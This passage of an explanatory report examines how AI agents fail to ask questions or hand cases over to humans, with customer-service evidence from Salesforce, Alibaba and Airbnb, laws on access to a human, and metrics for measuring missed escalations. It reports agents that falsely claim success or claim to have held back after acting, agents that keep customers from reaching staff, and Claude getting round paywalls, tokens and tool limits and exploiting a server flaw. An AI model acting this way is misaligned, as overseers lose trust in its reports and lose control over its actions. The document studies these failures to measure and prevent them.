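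It remains unclear how much such an instruction reduces early stopping and how many needed questions it suppresses. The closest evidence is the experiment by Trinh and colleagues with Codex and Claude Code, but it varied instructions to ask questions, not instructions to keep going.

A better instruction would be to finish everything possible, then ask about whatever is still blocked and list it as unfinished. The expense agent would file four receipts and ask for the amount on the fifth. But agents don't always follow such rules. Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after users told them not to, and others that marked tasks as done without the approval users had required.

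### Does pressure to avoid interventions cause false reports?

These studies provide strong evidence that agents falsely report success, but only weak evidence that pressure to avoid interventions causes it. None of them compares two copies of a model that differ only in whether training penalized questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favor responses that sound complete, but they didn't test this.

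Some of the results suggest other causes. Tosato's agents had access to every file they skipped, so they could have completed the review without help. Qwen often seemed to conclude wrongly that its actions had worked. An agent could behave either way even if asking questions carried no penalty.

Anthropic's account of a flaw in its training describes something closer to the proposed cause. Some computer-use tasks showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it the credentials, and the scoring rewarded attempts that guessed a password or otherwise got around the login. A missing password is a good reason to involve a human, but training rewarded the model for continuing without asking. When Anthropic tested its models on similar tasks without this flaw, every model tried to guess credentials in every run. But the test included no comparison model that had never received such rewards, and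 guessing a password is different from falsely reporting success.

Researchers could test the payoff explanation directly by training two copies of a model on tasks that neither can finish without help, and penalizing only one copy for asking questions. They would also vary how often false reports get caught. If the explanation is right, the penalty should increase false reports when checks are rare and make little difference when checks catch nearly all of them.

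## Failing to hand over to a human

In a handover, a human takes over the decision or the whole case, whereas after a clarifying question the agent gets an answer and carries on. The expense agent can ask an employee whether a dinner was with a client, but if the employee disputes a rejected claim, someone in the finance department has to decide, because nothing the employee says gives the agent authority to overrule the policy.

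A handover usually takes more of the human's time than a question, because the human has to read what has happened so far and then finish the case. Under the threshold rule, the agent should therefore be less ready to hand over than to ask. But the rule only makes sense when the agent has some chance of acting correctly. An agent without authority to grant a refund can't properly grant one, however confident it is, and a customer who insists on talking to a person won't be satisfied by a better guess from the agent.

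Customer service is the main example here because companies have long set targets for the deflection rate, the share of customer contacts that never reach staff.

### When a customer who gives up counts as a success

*Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, an October 2026 guide from the software vendor Unless, points out that the deflection rate also rises when a customer gives up and leaves. The table shows two ways a hypothetical company with 1,000 contacts a week could raise its deflection rate from 95% to 99%.

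| | Agent solved it | Staff took over | Customer gave up | Deflection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 700 | 50 | 250 | 95% |
| The agent gets better | 740 | 10 | 250 | 99% |
| Staff become harder to reach | 700 | 10 | 290 | 99% |

An agent can make staff harder to reach by repeating itself. Suppose 100 customers need a human, and 30% of those still in the chat leave each time the agent repeats an answer that didn't help. If the agent hands over at once, staff get 100 cases. If it repeats the answer three times first, 66 customers leave and staff get 34. Handovers drop by two thirds although the agent has solved nothing, and the 66 customers who left are counted as successes in the deflection rate.

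An agent can fail to hand over without trying to get rid of anyone. It may be overconfident about its next answer, or the company may have hidden the option to reach a person. But if training gives the agent a point for every contact that doesn't reach staff, handing over never earns a point. This scoring is worse than one that misses some errors, because an abandoned contact earns as many points as a solved one. Premature completion can have the same effect if the agent marks an unsolved case as resolved.

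Companies can catch some of these failures by counting customers who return with the same problem, but this count misses people who give up for good.

### Salesforce's help site

Salesforce, which sells business software, added its AI agent Agentforce to its support site in October 2024. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that staff were "high fiving each other" when only 1% of conversations went to a human. Then they read the conversations and found that the agent kept trying to help frustrated customers who wanted a person. Salesforce changed its approach, and the rate rose to about 5%. The site was handling 45,000 conversations a week by July 2025, and at that volume a 5% rate sends about 2,250 conversations a week to staff, compared with 450 at 1%.

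*Agentic AI doesn’t spell the end of human call centre workers* (Tredger, 2025) reports that Jim Roth, president of Salesforce Customer Success, wrote that a 1% handover rate had been Salesforce's goal and that the company had made reaching a human too difficult. The case is unusually good evidence because Salesforce set a target, met it and then found the harm by reading conversations. It also admitted the problem despite having a commercial reason to present its product as a success.

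The company's other figures are harder to reconcile. Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), from a few months earlier, gives a handover rate of 4%. The company calls this rate "purposeful" and says it does not aim to lower it. But in another interview in July 2025, Slowey said the rate had been 26% at launch and Salesforce had "driven it down" to 5%.

All of these numbers would fit if the rate was 26% in the first few weeks, dropped to 1%, and was then deliberately raised to 4 or 5%. However, the two accounts give different rates for the same early period, and neither mentions the other's number. VentureBeat presents 5% as a welcome rise from 1%, while Slowey's other interview presents it as a welcome fall from 26%.

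It's also unclear how much the easier access to staff helped. Joe Inzerillo, then Salesforce's chief digital officer, told VentureBeat that customer satisfaction rose, but gave no before-and-after figures. Salesforce had also rewritten the agent's instructions to make it more empathetic and removed help articles that contradicted or duplicated each other, and either change could have raised satisfaction.

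Salesforce reported that the agent resolved 84% of questions and handed over 4% of conversations to a human. If both percentages cover the same conversations, the other 12% ended with neither a resolution nor a handover. Some of these customers probably found what they needed and left without confirming it, and others probably gave up. The number who gave up may matter more than whether the handover rate was 4% or 5%.

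By April 2026, the site had handled 2.6 million conversations with a resolution rate of 63%, according to *Salesforce Flips the Support Script* (2026), a marketing blog that cites Salesforce's newsroom. Customers were about as satisfied as they were with human service. The resolution rate may have dropped from 84% because customers were asking harder questions, the company had adopted a stricter definition of "resolved," or the agent had become less helpful.

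Some of Salesforce's handovers don't depend on the agent's confidence. The company told the agent to send customers to a person whenever they have a question about renewing a contract. A rule like this is easy to check, and the agent can't satisfy it by repeating an answer.

### Escalation rates at other companies

The August *Agentic Enterprise Index* (Salesforce, 2026) reports a 32% escalation rate for agents that other businesses run on Salesforce's platform. This doesn't contradict the 5%, because Salesforce states that the index results don't reflect its own performance. The other businesses may have harder cases, less useful help articles or easier access to staff, so the gap doesn't show whose agents are better.

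The index also reports that agents solved seven out of ten customer service chats without human help, nearly the same as the 68% of chats that were not escalated. Salesforce may be counting every chat that didn't reach a human as solved, including those where the customer gave up.

The rate held steady while the agents' share of service sessions grew more than 170-fold over five quarters. Salesforce takes this as proof that agents can scale without making the customer experience worse. But the rate would also hold steady if abandoned chats replaced solved ones. The data also cover only businesses that ran agents every month from February 2025 to April 2026, so they exclude any company that switched its agent off because customers hated it.

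### A field experiment at Alibaba

The best evidence on handovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For two weeks, humans handled every chat. Then 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent for 17 days, while the other 345 continued as before.

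The agent handled only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats, and workers continued to handle the rest. A human supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time. An algorithm also escalated a chat when it detected a problem the agent couldn't solve or signs of frustration.

On the standardized problems, the agent made chats about 15% shorter but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The main analysis found no clear change in how many customers came back about the same issue within seven days. A second analysis, by the hour instead of by the day, found an increase, so the agent may have left a few more problems unsolved.

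Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 chats that the agent started with similar chats that humans handled from start to finish. The paper treats differences in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes. The table shows converted figures, so the paper's 64.6% reduction for chats without escalation appears as 48%.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
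|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Nearly two thirds of chats with Alibaba's agent ended with a human, compared with about 5% on Salesforce's help site. Judged by the number of interventions, Alibaba's agent would look much worse. But in the largest group of chats, those about technical problems, customers who were handed over to a human were about as satisfied as those who had a human throughout and came back no more often, though their chats were longer.

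Frustrated customers did much worse, and they reached a human much later. Dividing the averages in the paper suggests about seven exchanges with the agent before the handover, compared with about three for technical problems. The worker who took over sent about 10% fewer messages than in technical cases and did less to find information and offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought it was too late to save the chat. The workers hadn't simply stopped caring, since they showed just as much empathy as in the other cases.

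This fits what Salesforce staff saw in their own conversations, but it doesn't prove that earlier handovers would have fixed the problem. The study randomly assigned workers, not types of escalation. Chats were put in the frustrated group because the customer became frustrated, while many customers in the matched human chats never did. Some of the difference in ratings would therefore appear even if the handover had worked perfectly. The supervisors who stepped in early may also have chosen cases that looked easy to rescue.

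Pay may also have affected when supervisors stepped in. They earned the same for a standardized chat whether the agent or a human handled it, so taking over meant more work for no more money. This may help explain why they stepped in before the algorithm in only 12% of chats. It can't easily explain why they tried less hard with frustrated customers than with technical problems, since the pay was the same for both.

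The chats without escalation are the hardest to interpret. They took about half as long as human chats and did not lead to more repeat contacts, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think people disliked the agent's style of communication, not its solutions. Alternatively, some of these customers may have needed a human, given up and never come back. Only about one in six of the matched chats had a rating, so both explanations are uncertain.

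### When fewer handovers are an improvement

The Alibaba results also show why companies want fewer handovers. Cases with a technical handover took about 21% longer than cases that went to a human from the start, so using the agent saves time only if it can finish enough cases alone. When it did, customers got their answer in about half the time. A customer who wants to know where a parcel is gains little from waiting for a person.

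Needless handovers also lengthen the wait for customers who need a person. Suppose four employees can each handle six cases an hour, for a total of 24, and the agent hands over 30 an hour. The queue grows by six people every hour. If the agent correctly solved ten of those 30 cases itself, the queue would stop growing and the other 20 customers would reach a person sooner.

Workers' attention improved a little in the experiment too. Workers who supervised the agent earned ratings 0.09 points higher than the comparison group in the chats it didn't handle. They switched away from these chats less often and spent less time on other chats. Across all chats, including the agent's, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. An analysis of the agent's chats alone would have missed this benefit.

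Some customers prefer the agent. Salesforce says people ask it questions they might be embarrassed to ask a support engineer. One customer tried the agent while waiting for staff to answer a difficult question about email, got his answer and told the engineer to close the case.

Salesforce's fall from 26%, if it happened as Slowey described, may therefore have been mostly good. For example, the agent had struggled to choose between many articles on resetting passwords, and merging them would let it answer more customers correctly. The trouble came from pushing the rate down to 1% after the easy improvements had run out. To find the point where they run out, a company has to look at cases the agent didn't hand over, for instance by having people review a sample.

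### Laws on access to a human

Spain's Law 10/2025, published in December 2025, forbids companies to use automated systems as their only customer service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). A company that uses a chatbot must let customers ask for a person from the main menu, at the start of the conversation and at any point during it. The law defines such a person as a human who answers in real time and identifies themselves.

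Companies must meet 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. A customer who is unhappy with the employee can ask for a supervisor or a quality department. If the transfer isn't possible within three minutes, the company can call back, but only on the same working day. It also must not cut a customer off because the wait has been long.

Several provisions make it harder for a company to count a failed contact as a success. A phone call doesn't count as answered unless the customer can explain the problem and ask for a person. A company that refuses a customer's claim has to give precise reasons instead of a generic reply, and it can't close a case just because its own deadline has passed. It also has to prove that it complied.

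The law covers providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other consumer businesses with at least 250 employees, annual sales above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt, according to the Spanish law firm Monlex (2026).

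Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that EU consumers have no general right to demand a human when they deal with a chatbot, although a company can't make the chatbot its only contact channel. Existing rules require companies to provide contact details so that consumers can reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. The series adds that the EU's Court of Justice accepts that a chatbot can meet this duty in some circumstances.

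The gap may narrow under the EU's planned consumer law. According to Agence Europe's *Spain wants clear safeguards for minors in future Digital Fairness Act*, Spain wanted the law to guarantee "accessible and effective human assistance" and to stop companies from trapping people in automated loops. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, lists manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive products among its main subjects. Human assistance isn't on that list, though one of the detailed provisions could still cover it.

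Article 10 of the proposal, a broader rule, might help anyway. It would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Hiding the button for reaching a person might break this rule, but courts would have to decide. Parliament and the member states haven't yet taken positions, and the law would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

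A right to ask for a human would have prevented much of what Salesforce found, since those customers knew they wanted a person. That right doesn't help a customer who believes a wrong answer. If the agent says a valid warranty has expired, the customer may accept it and never ask for a person. The agent, or someone who checks its work, still has to recognize that the case needs a human.

### Working around a restriction instead of reporting it

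Agents outside customer service also fail to hand over cases. An agent that needs paywalled data, for example, might look for a way around the paywall instead of reporting that the data costs money and letting a human decide whether to pay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web-fetching tool. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier.

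Working around a restriction is harder to notice than blocking a customer. A frustrated customer knows something is wrong and may complain, but the person who gave an agent a research task may never learn that there was a restriction. If the agent returns the right data, the task is recorded as completed without human intervention.

Like the studies of false reports, Anthropic's report doesn't show that pressure to avoid interventions caused this behavior. Claude may have treated a restriction as an ordinary technical obstacle, like a broken link. In some automated evaluations, there may also have been no human to hand over to. The flawed login tasks in Anthropic's training, where the scoring rewarded workarounds, come closer to showing a cause.

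Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects real websites during tests, but customers' agents often need the web to do their work. The software running those agents could alert a human whenever an agent hits a fee, a login or a blocked address. These are much easier to detect than an ambiguous request, and the alert wouldn't depend on the agent deciding to report the problem. Blocking alone may not be enough, since Claude found a way around the fetching tool's existing limits.

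## Measuring whether an agent escalates when it should

A handover rate of 1% could have come from an excellent agent or from one that rarely let customers reach a human, and Salesforce's staff had to read conversations to find out which. To measure escalation properly, someone has to judge whether each case needed a human and compare that judgment with what the agent did, which gives four possible results.

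| | The case needed a human | The case didn't need a human |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escalated | Needed escalation | Unnecessary escalation |
| The agent acted alone | Missed escalation | Correct solo decision |

A count of escalations adds up the top row and leaves out the bottom one. If an agent makes $a$ needed escalations and $b$ unnecessary ones, and misses $m$, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{a}{a+b} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{a}{a+m} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+m}$$

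Precision falls when the agent escalates needlessly, and recall falls when it acts alone on cases that needed a human. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

### Three agents and 100 tasks

Suppose 20 of 100 tasks need a human. Agents A and B each escalate 10 tasks, but all of A's escalations are needed and only two of B's are. Agent C escalates 25 tasks, including 19 of the 20 that need a human. The cost column adds 1 for every escalation and 4 for every miss, as in the expense example. The last two rows show agents that use no judgment.

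| Agent | Escalations | Needed | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 18 | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | 82 |
| C | 25 | 19 | 1 | 76% | 95% | 0.84 | 29 |
| Never escalates | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| Always escalates | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 100 |

A and B escalate equally often and C escalates 15 more times, so C ranks last by number of escalations, even though it misses only one case and B misses 18. C ranks first, A second and B last by both F1 and cost. C's extra escalations are worthwhile as long as a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an escalation.

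F1 and cost rank the agents without judgment differently. B has a better F1 than an agent that never escalates, but it costs the company 2 more because it chooses so poorly when to escalate. Always escalating has a better F1 than B but is the most expensive policy in the table. A high F1 is a good sign, but a low one doesn't show whether the agent is worth running.

Precision also depends on what share of tasks need a human. C escalates 95% of the tasks that need one and 7.5% of the others. If only 2 of every 100 tasks needed a human and C behaved the same way, its precision would drop from 76% to about 21%. Comparing two agents' precision is therefore fair only if a similar share of their tasks needed a human, and a team that gives its agent easier work should expect precision to fall.

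### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues adapted F1 for HiL-Bench, where every task has three to five planted information gaps. One task can call for several questions, so their metric, Ask-F1, counts questions for precision and gaps for recall:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{questions that hit a gap}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{all gaps}} \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

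In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would overrate an agent that asks 46 useless questions.

Ask-F1 improves on counting questions, but it leaves out several things that matter in practice. One is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks two good questions and misses the other two gaps, while another asks eight questions and resolves all four. Both score 67%. On HiL-Bench, the first agent almost certainly fails the task, while the second can finish it after four wasted questions. Ask-F1 can also diverge from task success in real models. Of the four models in the main results, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 on software tasks but solved the most of them.

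Timing doesn't affect the score either. A question gets the same credit whether the agent asks it before starting to build or after building the wrong thing. At Alibaba, humans took over later when customers were frustrated than when they had technical problems, but a metric without timing would give both kinds of handover full credit.

Ask-F1 scores a question only on whether it addresses a gap. HiL-Bench's automated judge is good at deciding this. When it accepts a question, human annotators agree 97% of the time. But a question that covers three gaps gets credit for only one, so Ask-F1 rewards three separate interruptions, although a busy person would usually prefer one message with three questions.

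Finally, recall is undefined for a task without gaps, because the formula would divide by zero. HiL-Bench has no such tasks, so an agent that asks questions on every task, even when it doesn't need to, can do well there and still be tiresome to work with.

### Putting a price on each error

A cost-weighted score directly accounts for some errors being worse than others, but someone has to choose the weights. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) set the weights before running any models. They wrote 400 short healthcare episodes based on 40 scenarios, such as a prescription refill or a call about chest pain. In each episode, an agent has to answer, ask for a missing fact, decline or escalate. A correct decision about escalating earns 1 point, an unnecessary escalation loses 1 and a missed one loses 5.

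The healthcare score and the table above rank any set of agents identically, although the healthcare score's 5 to 1 ratio sounds stricter than the table's 4 to 1. Both treat a missed escalation as three times as bad as an unnecessary one. In the healthcare score, a correct decision earns 1 point, a miss loses 5 and an unnecessary escalation loses 1, so the two errors score 6 and 2 points below a correct decision. In the table, a miss has a penalty of 4 and any escalation has a penalty of 1, so a miss is 3 points worse than a needed escalation, and an unnecessary escalation is 1 point worse than not escalating. A penalty ratio therefore means little without the score for a correct decision. On the healthcare scale, A, B and C would score 0.40, −0.24 and 0.82 per task.

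The choice of ratio can decide which system scores better. The five open-weight models in the healthcare study missed between 32% and 97% of needed escalations, even when instructed to watch for uncertainty. Adding a simple controller that overrode the model when its stated confidence was low or the text contained warning signs cut the misses to between 12% and 24%, but caused more unnecessary escalations. The controller improved all five models' scores at ratios of 3 to 1 and above, but slightly lowered two models' scores at 1 to 1. Zheng and colleagues reported six ratios, from 1 to 1 up to 20 to 1, and noted that none of them estimates actual clinical harm. Other developers should also report several ratios so that readers can look up the one that fits their own work.

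In content moderation, a model that escalates fewer cases can have a higher expected cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests a method for deciding which moderation decisions to send to a human. With that method, GPT-4o escalated 38 cases at an expected cost of $29, while GPT-4o mini escalated 80 at an expected cost of $22. A team that minimized escalations would choose GPT-4o, even though its expected cost is about a third higher.

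### Reporting several numbers together

Many teams can't put a price on a miss. They can instead set a minimum for how often the whole system, agent and humans together, has to be right, and then look for the least human review that achieves it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for agents that audit patient records. The agent finishes each audit and states how confident it is, and a clinician reviews the audits below a confidence threshold. If the agent keeps a share $c$ of the cases and gets a share $r$ of those right, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the rest right, the system's reliability is

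$$R = c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

For example, if an agent keeps 80% of the cases and gets 90% of them right, and reviewers get 95% of the rest right, the reliability is 91%.

On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of 750 cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. Presumably Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A 76% target is low for clinical work, and the gap could change at a higher one.

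The method has two safeguards that an ordinary dashboard lacks. The team chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another, and the system passes only if a cautious lower estimate of its reliability clears the target. The method's weak point is $h$, which measures how well reviewers do on the escalated cases. If nobody has measured $h$, the method has to assume a value, and the escalated cases may be harder than average. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate how well reviewers must do for the system to pass, so a company can check whether its own reviewers meet that level.

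A report with several numbers can also reveal that two measures of the same thing disagree. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Airbnb compared an old and a new support assistant on about 2,700 users:

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that sent a user to a human on request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Responses that offered to connect a human | 9.56% | 2.49% |
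| Rate of actual handovers to a human | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Escalation fell by between 45% and 74% when measured by what the assistant wrote, but the rate at which humans took over hardly changed. The new assistant mostly stopped mentioning handovers that weren't going to happen. The first two rows would therefore have been a poor basis for cutting Airbnb's staff.

Zhao and colleagues take the steady handover rate as evidence that the new assistant wasn't missing cases. It is some evidence, but the same number of handovers could include different customers. Their other figures add support, though none is conclusive alone. On replayed conversations, the new assistant's escalation decisions were right 97.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the old one, and classifiers found no significant increase in risky responses about refunds, taxes or medical records. The share of users who solved their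 problem without a human rose by 5 points in this test, but the margin of error included no change.

### Why missed escalations are hard to count

Every metric above except precision depends on the number of missed escalations, which no log records. An escalation creates a message, a ticket or a transfer, but a missed one leaves only the record of a finished task that looks like all the others. A company can calculate precision from the escalations its staff have already seen, but to calculate recall it also has to look for missed escalations among tasks nobody has reviewed.

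Deploying an agent can make this worse. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes the problem for companies that use automated tests to decide which product changes need a live experiment. Once a company trusts the tests, it stops collecting results for the changes that pass. If changes to a support agent still pass but gradually stop helping customers, the remaining data can look exactly as it did before. The paper's remedy is to keep running live experiments on a random share of the changes that pass.

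### Planting the gaps

The simplest way to know how many cases needed a human is to create them. On HiL-Bench, annotators write the gaps and record the answers, so recall can be measured by counting. The limit on lost legitimate questions in Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe's experiment also depends on creating the cases.

Each planted gap has a single exact answer that the agent can't guess or look up, which makes the score reliable. But real requests often have gaps that the agent could probably fill by guessing, or that two colleagues would fill differently. An agent could have excellent recall on planted gaps and still be poor at these borderline cases, which make up much of the work.

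A system can also score well because it was built around the test's wording. The healthcare controller detected warning signs using text patterns written by someone who knew the test scenarios. In a separate check, the patterns caught all 30 original phrases but none of the paraphrases. They recognized "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea," and "not stated" but not "unspecified." They also raised a false alarm about a numb arm because they matched "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number." The main results therefore made the controller look much safer than it is.

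### Pairing each task with a near copy

AgentAbstain, a July 2026 benchmark from Liu and colleagues, pairs each task the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one where it should hold back. The two differ in a detail of the request, the tools or the data. In one altered task, a file gives its version as 2024 but the official registry lists 2025, so the agent should stop and report the mismatch. Software generated the 263 pairs. Three annotators checked a sample of 100, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed.

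The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which an agent gets both versions right. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $p$ gets both versions right with probability $p(1-p)$. This is 0% if the agent always acts or always refuses, and at most 25%.

Paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged 45.7% across 17 models. Models did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67%) and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). When a problem became visible only during the work, in 74% of the failures the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the problem but didn't act on it.

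Within each model, success at doing a task had, on average, a slightly negative correlation with success at holding back on its twin. All 17 models predate autumn 2026, and newer models score much higher on HiL-Bench, so these numbers may already be too pessimistic.

Agents with nearly the same paired score can behave very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it shouldn't have, while Opus correctly handled 76.5% and 79.0%. The benchmark contains equal numbers of both kinds of task, unlike real work. If agents should hold back on 5% of tasks and these rates carried over, Gemini would handle about 89% of all tasks correctly and Opus about 77%. Opus would then be the better choice only if failing to hold back were more than about 20 times as harmful as failing to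 complete an ordinary task.

The benchmark also separates what an agent did from what it told the user. These are the results for the versions that called for restraint:

| Did the agent go ahead? | Did it say it was holding back? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

Only the behavior in the top row counts as correct. In the bottom row, the agent acts and then claims to have held back. Several agents canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A log that counts messages in which the agent stops and consults the user would record this as an escalation, even though it came too late to help. The same log would miss the silent stops in the second row, which are harmless in themselves but leave the user waiting because they don't know the agent has stopped.

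### Reviewing a random sample

Tests show what an agent does in test cases. To find out how many escalations the agent misses in real work, a company has to review some of the runs the agent didn't escalate.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and escalates 50, of which 40 needed a human. Its precision is 80%. Reviewers then read a random 200 of the other 950 runs and find 10 that should have gone to a human. That is 5%, so the agent probably missed about 48 of the 950. In total, about 88 runs needed a human and the agent escalated 40 of them, so its recall is about 46%. Without the review, the team would know only the precision and could overlook the missed escalations.

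The estimate is rough. With 10 misses in 200 runs, the true number of misses among the 950 could easily be anywhere from about 26 to 85, which puts recall between about 32% and 61%. Even if the reviewers had found no misses, there could still be around 14 among the 950, and recall could be as low as 74%.

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years, because they have to show that a search through millions of documents found most of the relevant ones. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that estimating recall to within 5 points, at 95% confidence, takes a random sample with about 385 relevant documents, and calls this approach prohibitively expensive in many settings. In the example, about 9% of runs need a human, so finding 385 of those would take a sample of around 4,400 runs. If 1% needed a human, it would take 38,500. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*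 (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can estimate recall. A small company probably can't measure its agent's recall to within a few points, but it can still find out whether recall is closer to 40% or 90%, which is often what it needs to know.

Reviewers can use their time better by concentrating on doubtful runs, provided they also check a random sample of the others. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewing every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. An error found in a 10% spot check then counts as ten, because about nine others like it went unread. Without this weighting, the agent would look much safer than it is.

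Their method uses the weighted errors to adjust the threshold, to try to keep the share of errors that escape review at a chosen level. This is the same as keeping recall at a chosen level if "needed a human" means that the agent was wrong. With a target of 10% and spot checks of 10%, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold 80 times as much as an error found below the threshold lowers it, and the threshold settles where the increases and decreases balance.

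Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works whatever the quality of the confidence scores, although bad scores mean more reviewing. If $n$ is the expected number of errors, $\gamma$ the share of spot checks and $\eta$ the size of the threshold's steps, the expected share of escaped errors is within

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

of the target. With both $\eta$ and $\gamma$ at 0.1, that is 2 percentage points after 1,000 errors but 20 points after 100. The guarantee is therefore weakest for agents that rarely go wrong. It also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the cases they read, which the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code gives some reason to doubt.

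### Waiting for later signals

Some missed escalations show up later, when a customer gets in touch again, a user reverts the code or an auditor rejects the expense claim. These signals are easy to collect and come from real work, but they are noisy.

At Alibaba, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. If 5% of an agent's unescalated chats needed a human, and 80% of those customers came back, compared with 43% of the rest, the overall rate would rise from 43% to about 45%. A busy week or a delivery problem could easily raise it by as much. Wang and colleagues could detect fairly small changes because, unlike a company that only tracks its repeat rate over time, they had a randomized comparison group and hundreds of thousands of chats.

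Customers who have given up send no such signal. Airbnb partly makes up for this with an outreach program that reviews flagged conversations and then contacts the customers. The program catches some missed escalations in time to repair them, but only in flagged conversations.

Delayed outcomes also distort the measurement. A disputed payment may take weeks to turn out to be fraud, so the newest cases look better than they are. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) relies only on randomized audits whose outcomes are already known, and leaves cases with human analysts where those audits don't support automation. The same caution makes sense for a new agent, because a first month of clean results may mean only that nobody has complained yet.

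### Who decides that a case needed a human?

All of these methods depend on someone judging whether a case needed a human. Different reviewers may base that judgment on whether the agent got the answer wrong, whether it lacked the authority to act, or whether a sensible colleague would have wanted to be asked. An agent that approves a refund without authority has missed an escalation by the authority test, even if a manager would have approved the same refund.

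People agree well on easy cases but less on hard ones. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two annotators sorted 80 search queries into clear and ambiguous. They disagreed on four, all from a group of 20 clear queries chosen to be hard. Disagreement was thus 5% overall but 20% among the hard cases, where an agent's judgment matters most. Both annotators helped write the paper, and people who haven't discussed the categories would probably agree less.

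In the healthcare episodes, a single author decided which actions were right, and no clinician checked those decisions. The author accepted more than one action in 62 of the 400 episodes. Without those episodes, the controller no longer improved the largest model's score. Depending on the model, 6 to 10 of the controller's supposedly unnecessary escalations were on the author's list of acceptable actions. A benchmark that allows only one right answer per case would have counted them as errors.

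Reviewers' standards can matter as much as the size of the sample. In the example with 1,000 runs, a lenient reviewer might count 5 misses among the 200 and a strict one 15. Recall would then be 63% or 36%, a spread about as large as the one from chance. Having two people judge part of the sample separately shows how large this problem is. In *SWE-chat*, annotators rated how successful coding sessions were and discussed every session where their ratings differed by more than 20 points.

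The other difficulty is that a reviewer who knows how a decision turned out may mistake luck for good or bad judgment. Suppose an agent should escalate when it is less than 75% sure, and it is right to be 90% sure about each of 100 decisions. It should act on all of them, and about 10 will turn out wrong. The reviewer will probably record those 10 as missed escalations, even though the agent was right not to ask. The reviewer may also overlook a case where the agent should have asked but instead made a guess that had a 40% chance of being right and happened to work.

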